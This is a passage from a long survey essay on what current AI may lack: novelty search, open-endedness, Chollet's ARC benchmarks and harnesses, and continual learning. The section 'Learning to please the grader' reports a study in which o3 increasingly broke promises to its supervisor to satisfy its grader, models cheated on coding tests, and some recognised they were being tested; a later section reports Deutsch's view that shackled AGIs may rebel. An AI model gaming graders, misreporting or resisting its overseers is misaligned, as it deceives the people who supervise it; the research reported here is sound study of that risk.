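The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley found a case where having an objective makes it harder to reach. One way to evolve a controller for a robot in a maze is to keep whichever versions finish closest to the exit. If there is a dead end right beside the exit, the robots get stuck there, because any route out first takes them further from the exit. In *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), they instead rewarded robots for finishing somewhere new, measured by the average distance from a robot's final position to the nearest positions other robots had reached.

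This search, which got no credit for approaching the exit, found it significantly more reliably than the search rewarded for getting closer. The method also worked better for teaching a two-legged robot to walk. A robot rewarded for distance tends to learn to fall as far forward as it can. If novelty is rewarded instead, the search soon runs out of new ways to fall, and the robot then has to stay upright to do anything new. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley argue more generally that measuring progress toward an ambitious objective usually doesn't reveal the steps that lead to it.

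This supports Deutsch's claim that pursuing a fixed objective can cut off the ideas needed to reach it. But novelty was itself a fixed score, and the experimenters chose what counted as different, so the result doesn't support abandoning fixed criteria altogether. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) describes an alternative that breaks an objective into many smaller ones and selects programs by different sub-objectives at different times. This method solved deceptive problems without rewarding variety.

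### What open-endedness means

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave a formal definition of a system that keeps producing new things. An observer watches a series of products, such as aircraft designs, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products, and let E be the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

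- **Novelty:** for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** for any t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Under the first condition, someone who stops watching after 100 designs will always find later ones that are harder to predict. Under the second, someone who watches 400 designs will predict the 500th better than someone who watched 100. Television static eventually fails the first condition, because once you know it is random there is nothing more to learn. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels fails the second, because earlier channels don't help you predict the next.

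By this definition, Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended for human observers. As it trained, it kept finding strategies that surprised experts, who could then learn from them. They don't count a language model trained on a fixed collection of text, since an observer could in principle learn everything in that collection. They cite Deutsch and agree that a superhuman AI will have to create and refute its own explanations. But AlphaGo could never decide to stop playing Go, so a system can be open-ended in their sense without any autonomy in the third sense. Their definition measures whether a system keeps producing new things rather than who decides what it produces.

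*Habitats*, from Google DeepMind, goes further by letting the goals themselves evolve. One language model reviews a population of goals and suggests what kind is missing, and another writes new goals as short programs. The system trains a separate agent on each new goal and scores every agent on every goal. A goal survives only if the agent trained on it outperforms all the others on that goal and beats chance. In one test world, agents could move cards between a deck, a hand and a table, but the cards had no predefined purpose.

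The final agents were on average 1.8 times as varied across four such worlds as those from a version without the planning model. Bolouri and colleagues then taught a controller to switch between agents from the card world on ten tasks those agents hadn't seen. The controller did better after 10,000 practice rounds than new agents trained on each task for 20,000. Inventing goals without a particular use in mind had produced skills that were useful later.

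This is closer to Deutsch's picture, because the system proposes goals and rejects some of them. But it rejects them by a rule that people wrote and that it can't change, and the individual agents don't question their goals. Letting the system revise the rule would require another rule for judging revisions, and Deutsch would ask who chose that one. But people face the same regress, because they criticize their standards using other standards, and they got the first ones from their genes and their parents.

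### Learning to please the grader

Some direct evidence now supports Deutsch's warning about reward. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI to find out whether training teaches models to satisfy their grader, the automated process that scores their work, even when users or developers want something else. Helping people and earning a high score usually require the same behaviour, so the researchers had to make the two aims conflict.

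In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, when only that tool would let them finish the job.

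| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted the task done | Broke it when it believed the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. There was a similar trend for choices with no moral importance, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. During training, models increasingly sided with the grader against users, leaders and an invented European law. The models' behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of those others.

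These versions of o3 had received no safety training. The upward trend comes from a single training run and was weaker on some tasks than others, and most of the tasks were short. But Højmark and colleagues found supporting evidence in two models whose training by Redwood Research, a safety organization, had led them to cheat on coding tests. In one of these models, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

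These results suggest that when the model broke a promise against its developers' wishes, it was acting less like an independent thinker than like an employee who ignores the customers to please the boss. In another example, a user asked for an odd number, and the model gave an even one because it had seen that the grader rewarded even numbers.

The study contains a real instance of Deutsch's disobedience exam. Some models recognized that the researchers were testing whether models would side with graders, and one reasoned that it should choose the users because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preferences in the question.

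The experiment shows that one kind of reward, in one important case, made a model more dependent on its grader. It doesn't prove that reward must have this effect, or that reward can't produce an independent thinker. The coin-seeking agent never even represented its reward. The experiment also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. The second kind of model would have an aim beyond pleasing the grader, though not necessarily one it had chosen.

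### A person with rights, or a danger

Deutsch regards an AGI as a person, so he thinks building one that couldn't help playing chess would be as wrong as raising a child to be incapable of choosing a path in life. The summary of his Cambridge talk with Siskin describes attempts to shackle an AGI's thinking as slavery. By contrast, he thinks humiliating work can't harm today's AI.

Other people also connect rights with autonomy, but the connection depends on what they mean by autonomy. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* distinguishes a robot that makes decisions without a human in the loop from a being that can live by its own moral convictions. Only the second kind of autonomy seems like a reason to give something a vote, since even a robotic lawnmower can work unsupervised.

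Deutsch admits that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". He would give them full rights and raise them as members of an open society. He argues that members of such a society don't generally turn to violence, and that slaves are entitled to rebel. He thinks courts could restrain criminal AGIs with fines that cut their access to computers. He also expects people to use the same technology to speed up their own thinking, so AGIs wouldn't outclass them.

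Much of this depends on timing, because AGIs and people will be very unequal for a period if AGIs can run on faster hardware years before people can connect their brains to it. Deutsch also argues that forcing a mind to pursue a single goal makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties, which would limit the damage a fanatical machine could do. The proofs of 2026 count against this claim, because systems trained on fixed rewards overcame difficulties that mathematicians had failed to overcome for decades.

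Deutsch's critics doubt that freedom would make such a machine safe. Totschnig thinks a machine might one day make its own law, but asks how confident we can be that this law would include respect for human beings. Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, warn that AI systems doing research without human control might carry out immoral studies that harm people. Hughes and colleagues see a problem in the design, since an open-ended system is meant to be unpredictable and often has no clear objective that its owners could correct. They want people to be able to understand and direct such a system, whereas Deutsch would regard some kinds of direction as oppression.

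Both sides would have to decide which machines are persons, and a mistake either way could be serious. People who keep control of a real thinker may be enslaving it, while freeing a machine that has only learned to produce what its grader rewards removes the only constraint on its behaviour.

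## Learning an unfamiliar task from little experience

A critic can object to how a machine learns without asking who chooses its goals. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) assumes that a system is trying to get good at a task and focuses on how much experience it needs to do so. Most people can learn a new card game in an evening, while the best game-playing programs of 2019 needed the equivalent of many human lifetimes of practice.

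Chollet, who worked at Google when he wrote the paper and later co-founded ARC Prize, makes a missing-part claim. He disagrees fundamentally with Deutsch, who thinks a mind either can create explanations or can't. Chollet thinks general intelligence comes in degrees and always applies to a limited range of tasks. He compares the mind to the human body, which evolved for life on the savanna and can also climb Everest and play basketball, but would not last long on Venus. If he is right, a machine can be partly intelligent, and researchers can measure its progress.

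### How developers buy skill

Chollet argues that developers can make a program very good at a task they know about in advance without making it more intelligent. They can build in their own knowledge, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or supply more training data. For example, a program could store millions of screens from a video game, each with a good move, and respond to a new screen by finding the most similar stored one and playing its move. With enough stored screens the program would play superbly, but adding more screens from this one game would never make it better at any other.

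His real example is OpenAI Five, which practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. It learned a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

Skill is good evidence of intelligence in people, because anyone who plays chess well must have learned to. A machine may have got its skill in some other way. Chollet uses this difference to answer the complaint that sceptics change the test for intelligence whenever a computer does something new. He says that no single skill was ever the right test, and that only a test of learning many new skills would be. If a machine passes a good test of that kind, he can't consistently dismiss the result as he dismissed chess.

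### A formula for learning

Chollet's full definition covers several lines of mathematics. For learners who reach the same skill at equally valuable tasks, it comes down to this:

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

He measures all three quantities against the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Prior knowledge is how much of that solution the learner's starting state supplies. Experience is the relevant information from practice that the learner hasn't already absorbed. Generalization difficulty is how much of the solution is still missing after combining the starting state with the simplest behaviour that would have worked during practice.

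Suppose Ana and Ben learn to play an unfamiliar card game equally well. Both know other card games, which gives each of them a fifth of what they need. Each hand they play contains information worth 2% of the solution. Ana learns the game in 10 hands. Ben needs the same lessons repeated, so he takes 100. A third player is a program whose author wrote the complete strategy into it.

| | Prior knowledge | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Result |
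|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| Program with the strategy built in | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three play equally well, so a test of skill would give them the same score. By Chollet's measure, Ana is about five and a half times as intelligent as Ben on this task. The ratio is less than ten because both also relied on what they knew beforehand.

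Practising on thousands of similar puzzles lowers a model's result on a puzzle about coloured squares, but reading an encyclopedia hardly does, because only relevant knowledge counts. This effect matters a great deal for language models, but nobody can calculate it for a real system because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that solves a task.

Some readers also doubt that the formula captures everything people mean by intelligence. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, makes this objection but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. Chollet offers the definition as a useful target for research and says that others may be valid too.

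### A puzzle and a game

Since the formula can't be calculated, Chollet designed a test meant to keep its terms constant. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles that rely on knowledge he considers close to innate in people, such as what an object is. Each puzzle has its own rule, so practice on one shouldn't reveal the rule of the next.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes the test's format. The solver typically sees two to six pairs of grids. Each grid has up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. If the rule is that objects fall, for example, coloured shapes float in the first grid of each pair and lie at the bottom of the second. The solver then gets a new grid with different shapes and has to produce the finished version.

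ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games that come with no instructions. In the game cd82, one action rotates a container and another pours paint. The player has to discover that the aim is to copy the picture in the top left corner, and that the way to do it is to line up the container before dipping it.

According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had identified what the rotating action did by its fourth step and what the pouring action did by its sixth, but it never put the two together. In another game, about combinations of keys, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched what it saw to the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves on that theory. Chollet's account of skill predicts mistakes like this one, since the model relied on the nearest thing it had seen before.

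### From 0% to 100%

For years language models scored very low on these tests. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that people would have to update all their intuitions about what AI could do.

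ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with harder puzzles that untrained people could still solve. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report that Chollet co-wrote, gives the best score in that year's competition as 24%, at a computing cost of 20 cents per puzzle. Commercial models that weren't subject to the competition's computing limits did better. By December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) had recorded 37.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system, built by the company Poetiq, that repeatedly refined a model's answers. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring above 90% on both versions of ARC-AGI by July 2026.

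The same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Alberto thought this was scandalously bad compared with people but scandalously good compared with GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43% three months earlier. He added that models would master the test by the end of the year if the trend continued, and they did so in two months.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Developer's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
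| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The December figures come from the results ARC Prize announced on the 4th, which Faisal summarizes. The foundation also runs competitions for systems that work offline and are open to inspection. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, and three other teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, which left its $700,000 grand prize unclaimed.

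### What the model is allowed to remember

Astra's two September scores come from the same model, so the 37-point gap is due to the harness around it. The games take many moves, and the harness determines what information remains available to the model between moves.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in July the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. In September, ARC Prize's standard harness carried forward only the notes a model selected. The Provider Adapter, which produced the 99.9%, saves the reasoning itself in a form that outsiders can't read, and it condenses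 the earlier part of a long conversation instead of deleting it.

Under the standard harness, a model starts each move with only a list of earlier moves and its own notes, whereas the Provider Adapter lets it remember the whole game. A good model could learn to write excellent notes, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to cope in these conditions. The standard harness also treats every company's model alike. But the human testers could remember their earlier moves, so the Provider Adapter gives a fairer comparison with people.

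*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) puts the most emphasis on the gap between harnesses. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's adapter, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. At the "none" setting there is presumably little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit may come from keeping a better record of the game. Constantin also points out that many reports, including one on the same website, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses.

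The headline is overstated, however. OpenAI had already given Sol retained reasoning and condensed history in July, and Sol scored only 38.3%, on public games that seem easier than the hidden ones. Astra also scored far higher than Sol in the standard harness, so the new model made a very large difference in both comparisons.

A harness can do much more than preserve memory. By the end of July, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, several custom-built systems had reached 99% or 100% on the public games, one of them for only $400. Developers could study those games beforehand. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a model that scored 97.1% with a hand-built harness on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't, which suggests that the high score came mostly from the designers' intelligence.

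Chollet's standard for which harnesses and settings to allow is about right. In a statement reported by The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that are made for the test or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer can use, as long as the tester reports them and the cost. OpenAI's settings meet this standard because the company uses them in its ordinary products.

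### Fewer moves than people

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on the number of actions as well as on success. The score for a level is the ratio of the human baseline to the number of actions the model took, squared. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. So a low score can mean that a model succeeded inefficiently or that it failed. A typical person would also score below 100%. At launch, the baseline came from the second-best of ten players, and OpenAI used the published records to estimate that the average tester would score 48%.

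For its September comparison, ARC Prize used an easier standard: the median number of actions taken on each level by the people who finished it. It had tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96.0% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer. Excluding people who gave up makes the human figure look better, if anything, so the median person who played probably did worse.

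The foundation's staff found that leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to grasp it, and that once they grasp it, they play about as efficiently as people. Before the launch, the staff had thought that even an AI that could finish the games might need many more actions than a person, because it would have to explore more.

Astra's notes partly show what it learned about the games. ARC Prize found that it turned each game into a compact set of rules and objects, using a shorthand it invented as it played. In a game with coloured mechanisms that lengthen and shorten, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. Another note matched each operation to the coordinates of the control that performed it. These notes describe how a particular game works, which Opus 4.7 had failed to do for the paint game.

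Astra went further in a third harness, which let it run code. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, then added one for the combat rules and another for the patrols. It wrote a fourth to check its predictions against the screen. The human testers had no such tools, or even a scratch pad, so this run shouldn't be compared with theirs. But the checking program matters because it let Astra discover that its account of the game was wrong.

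### Whether the missing part has turned up

The results appear to refute Chollet's objection. His foundation designed games to expose a specific inability and kept many of them hidden. For the first few months, leading models scored below 1%. Then a language model solved nearly all of the games, usually in fewer moves than people. In 2019 Chollet had compared deep learning to the table of stored screens, which has no good move for a game unlike any it contains. But he allowed that methods derived from deep learning might generalize better, provided somebody measured their generalization directly. ARC-AGI-3 is his foundation's attempt to do that.

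ARC Prize is more cautious about the result. It calls Astra a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization" but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. This is consistent with its statement at the launch that mastering the test would not prove AGI. The games are small and follow strict rules. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a definite goal to find. Tasks such as running a school rarely work this way.

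The technical report from January 2026 argues that models' reasoning was still "constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that they reasoned well only about the kinds of material they had trained on. ARC Prize had found an example in Google's Gemini 3. The model received the puzzles as grids of digits, without being told which colour each digit stood for. Its reasoning named the correct colours anyway, so it had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC data.

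Hidden games prevent a model from memorizing the answers, but a company can write thousands of similar games and train on those. Outsiders can't tell how much such training contributed to Astra's score. Counting actions measures only the experience term in Chollet's formula, which treats practice on similar games as prior knowledge. In the card game example, a rival who needed half of Ana's experience, 0.1 instead of 0.2, would still be less intelligent than Ana by this formula if the rival's prior knowledge were above 0.3.

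People bring practice too, since many of the testers had no doubt played plenty of video games. So Astra's result is strong evidence that a system built on a language model can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game from little experience of that game. It is much weaker evidence that Astra learns as efficiently as a person once everything it learned beforehand is counted. Astra's discoveries also stay in its notes and saved reasoning after the game and don't change the model.

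### Seven million parameters

Some very small systems also do surprisingly well, at least on the ARC puzzles. The winner of the 2025 paper prize, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, has about 7 million parameters, a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's 70 billion. It repeatedly revises a draft answer, and ARC Prize lists its scores as about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Another prize-winning system, CompressARC, has no pretraining. It trains a network only on the puzzle it is trying to solve, yet it solved between 20% and 34% of ARC-AGI-1.

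Cognizant's model has 75 million parameters and scored about 76% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Training it from scratch and producing the answers took a little over four hours on one processor. Faisal mentions a model of almost the same size that reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Case and Danger's program uses no neural networks and instead searches for a short set of rules that reproduces the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each. It scored 31.53% when combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, which had scored 24% alone.

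These results show that a system doesn't need to be enormous to infer a rule from a few examples. But they also make the puzzles less convincing as a test of general intelligence, because none of these systems could do an unrelated task such as writing a letter. Cognizant's engineers designed their network around two-dimensional grids and trained it on altered copies of ARC puzzles, so its skill came largely from prior knowledge and data.

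The small networks also lose most of their advantage on harder puzzles. Cognizant's network fell from 76% on the first version to about 17% on the second, and the Tiny Recursive Model fell from 45% to 8%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both. Large models evidently have some ability that carries over to harder puzzles. It could come from size, broad training or long reasoning, but these scores aren't enough to distinguish among the three.

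### Chollet's change of emphasis

In June 2024, when language models were still scoring in single figures, Chollet told Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years. His reasons were that OpenAI's success had led the leading laboratories to stop publishing their research, and that excitement about language models had drawn money and talent away from other ideas. He regarded language models as an off-ramp on the way to AGI.

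His tone changed only six months later, after o3. He called its ability to adapt to new tasks a genuine breakthrough, but he didn't credit scale. He guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning, written in ordinary language, until it found one that solved the puzzle. If so, o3 was a language model with an added component, roughly the kind he had been recommending since 2019, when he urged researchers to build systems that write a new program for each task.

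Much of his argument holds under that interpretation. Scaling in the strict sense did fail on his puzzles, since GPT-4o was vastly bigger than the systems of 2019 and hardly better at them. But his claim that language models are an off-ramp still doesn't hold. The laboratories reached o3 and then Astra by adding to language models, so work on language models was part of the route to the ability he said they lacked.

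By July 2026, Chollet was discussing which settings made a test of OpenAI's model fair. He also reviewed the September post that called Astra a step change. He could still be right that other approaches would have reached this point sooner if they had received the money, but no one can check.

His test for AGI remains open-ended. He wrote in the o3 announcement that we will know AGI has arrived when we can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC Prize has had to replace its tasks twice, the second time after about a year, and is working on a fourth version aimed at invention.

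## Continuing to learn after training

Astra's discoveries don't change its weights, which matters little in a short game but would matter a great deal in a job. Many people who think current AI lacks some essential part say that part is continual learning, the ability to learn from experience after the main training ends and retain both the new knowledge and the old.

### Six months on the job

Suppose a company hires a video editor. After six months she knows which jokes her boss always cuts, and she works faster and has better judgement. Her brain has changed, so she would still be good at the job if she lost all her notes.

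Suppose the company uses a language model instead, and the model's harness saves six months of notes on every request and complaint. The model's general knowledge, such as grammar or film-making, is in its weights, which stay fixed while people use it. The notes affect the model only when the harness puts them into the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. If someone deletes the notes, the model will handle requests as it did on its first day.

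The video editor example comes from Patel, who called the lack of continual learning "a huge huge problem" in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten. If he rewrote a model's first few paragraphs, its later suggestions improved, but when the session ended it lost what it had learned about his taste. Summaries didn't solve the problem, because they left out the reasons for hard-won improvements, which Anthropic's programming agent would then often undo.

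Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, writing down what went wrong and handing the notes to a new student, who has to play Charlie Parker without any practice. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

The comparison slightly understates how much notes can help a model. A professional saxophonist who joins a band can learn a lot from a page of advice, because it adds to a skill the player already has. Notes could therefore be enough if most of what an employee learns in six months is facts and preferences, but that is less likely if the job needs a skill the model didn't learn in training.

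### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

The obvious alternative is to keep updating the weights, but this has two technical obstacles. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new overwrites what it already knew, because the same weights store both.

Even a network with two weights can lose an old lesson while learning a new one. Suppose it multiplies its first input by a and its second by b, then adds the results. Both weights start at zero. In the first lesson, inputs of 1 and 1 should give 2, so training raises both weights to 1. In the second, inputs of 1 and 0 should give 3. Because the second input is 0, b doesn't affect the answer, and training raises only a, to 3. The network now gets the second lesson right but answers 4 instead of 2 on the first. Weights of 3 and −1 would satisfy both lessons, and training on the two together would find them.

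Developers use the same remedy on a larger scale by mixing old data with new. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, adds that the brain's hippocampus stores new memories quickly and fairly separately, while the neocortex changes gradually.

The other obstacle is loss of plasticity, in which a network that has learned many things becomes worse at learning anything new. In the main experiment, reported in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long sequence of tasks and trained the same network on each in turn. Standard networks gradually did worse on later tasks than on earlier ones of similar difficulty, until they learned no better than a shallow network, which has too few layers to build up complicated features from simple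 ones. The same thing happened in reinforcement learning, and across many variations in the network and the training method.

An earlier account of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), describes two ways to reduce the loss of plasticity. Penalizing large weights helped substantially, especially when the researchers also made small random changes to the weights. Their own method, continual backpropagation, resets a few little-used units after each example, which restores some of the randomness that a new network starts with. This method seemed to preserve plasticity indefinitely.

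Later work has looked for why networks lose plasticity. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) found that deep networks without the non-linear step don't lose it. But such networks can represent only straight-line relationships, so a designer has to balance the ability to keep learning against the ability to learn complicated relationships. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites several competing explanations, including units that go dormant and changes in the curvature of the loss function.

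These results are a serious warning about a machine meant to learn for decades. They are weaker evidence about a language model's first six months of use, because developers already train such models in several stages, and the models learn a great deal in the later ones.

### Sutton's argument from experience

Sutton was one of Dohare's co-authors, but his main objection to language models applies even before they are deployed. In the September 2025 interview, which Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, he argues that to learn from experience, a system must be able to tell whether it did the right thing. It can judge an action only against a goal, and a prediction only against what happens next. A model that imitates text has neither a goal nor a way to check its predictions against what happens next. It learns what a person said in some situation, not what would have happened if it had said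 something else. When it talks to a user, no reply counts as the right one, so it can't learn from the conversation.

Patel objected that you can ask a model what it expects the user to say next. Sutton agreed that the model would answer, but said it would not change if the user then said something else. In his sense, a system is surprised only if an unexpected event changes it, so the model is never surprised.

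Patel also suggested that imitation could give a model a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, and that imitation doesn't define any truth to guess at. He conceded that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle. But he thinks, as in the bitter lesson, that it has always turned out badly in practice because researchers get locked into it.

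He doesn't think better training can remove the need to learn on the job, because the world is too big. No training set could include the tastes of one particular client.

Sutton's alternative is an agent that learns all its life from a stream of sensations, actions and rewards. It has four parts:

| Part | What it does | Example for a video editor |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Chooses what to do in the present situation | Keep the joke |
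| Value function | Predicts how well things will turn out | This cut will probably do well |
| Perception | Works out what the present situation is | The client is in a hurry |
| Transition model | Predicts the consequences of an action | If the joke goes, the client will want it back |

The value function lets the agent learn from a reward that is years away. Sutton helped to invent the method, temporal-difference learning. After each step, the agent calculates

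δ = r + V(after) − V(before)

where r is any immediate reward and V is the predicted total of future rewards. Suppose the founder of a company counts success as 1 and failure as 0, and thinks it has a 5% chance of succeeding. Signing a large customer raises the estimate to 8%. No money has arrived, so δ is 0 + 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03. This positive number immediately strengthens whatever behaviour won the customer, perhaps ten years before the founder could sell the company. The transition model learns from everything the agent observes, so it doesn't have to wait for rewards.

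This design would let a machine learn continually, but it wouldn't satisfy Deutsch, because someone or something other than the agent chooses the reward. Sutton says the reward can be anything, such as winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts. He would also add a reward for understanding the environment better.

### Whether models already get feedback

Patel pointed out in the interview that models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after developers gave them the goal of solving problems correctly. Sutton accepted that a system can have a goal in mathematics, but he thinks mathematics is different because it only requires working out consequences, while learning about the empirical world requires acting in it.

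Sutton's argument that language models don't learn from the consequences of their actions is sound for pretraining, but companies no longer release models that have had only pretraining. In later training, a coding agent runs a program, gets an unexpected error and tries something else, and the reward then changes its weights, so it does learn from the consequences of its actions. His argument still applies once the model goes into use, because this kind of learning then stops.

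In a comment on Patel's 2025 essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that even this is a difference of degree. He thinks people mostly learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. AI is worse than people at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt, but it is improving at both.

The second gap is very large. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and sees about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many.

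### Could six months fit into the context window?

Models learn much faster from their context than from training, so perhaps they could keep learning without changing their weights. The same estimate assumes a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour. Our video editor would take in about 2.1 million words, or a little under 3 million tokens, over 26 forty-hour weeks. In January 2026, several companies' models could take one to two million tokens, so the words she reads and hears would nearly fit.

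According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an hour of video takes about a million tokens, so six months of video would take about a billion.

Memory is also a problem. Patel's June 2026 essay gives the example of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, which stores about 320 kilobytes of working data for every token in its context. At that rate, six months of one person's words would need about 900 gigabytes, more than six times the size of the model's weights. Averaged over the 15 trillion training tokens, the weights store only 0.075 bits per token, about 35 million times less than the model stores in context. Newer designs compress the working data, but Patel thinks some compression is part of learning, because people remember the few lessons that matter rather than a transcript of every day.

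Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI takes the opposite view. According to Transformer, he thinks that if developers keep scaling, they will get something indistinguishable from human continual learning "for free". Astra's puzzle scores jumped when its harness had a better memory, which gives his view some support, but those games are much shorter than a job.

Developers can also retrain a model repeatedly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, expects companies to add a round of training on recent work every week and eventually every day. Something like this already works for one narrow task, suggesting edits to code. The programming tool Cursor trains its model on which suggestions people accept, over more than 400 million requests a day. But all those requests train the model for the same task. As of June, Patel knew of no product whose weights were trained differently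 for different users, because one person's work doesn't supply enough data. Continual learning therefore depends partly on the efficient learning that Chollet wants.

### Attempts to change the weights in use

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the technique for changing a model over time "has not been cracked yet". In the interview, *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* (Kantrowitz), he said AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, and listed continual learning first among the likely ones. He regards learning as synonymous with intelligence. But he is sure that large models like today's will be a key component of AGI. He therefore thinks current AI is missing a part, and rejects the claim that building an independent thinker is a different problem.

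His own company has produced some of the best-known attempts. Titans, which Google published in December 2024, puts a small memory network beside a large model whose weights stay fixed. The small network changes its weights whenever something unexpected happens. The system is responding to surprise in Sutton's sense, although only part of it changes.

In November 2025 Google followed it with Nested Learning, in which some layers change quickly and others slowly, so that new information doesn't immediately overwrite the old. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. However, it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests didn't measure whether it could pick up new skills in real work. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz,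 the paper's lead author, also doubted that it was enough.

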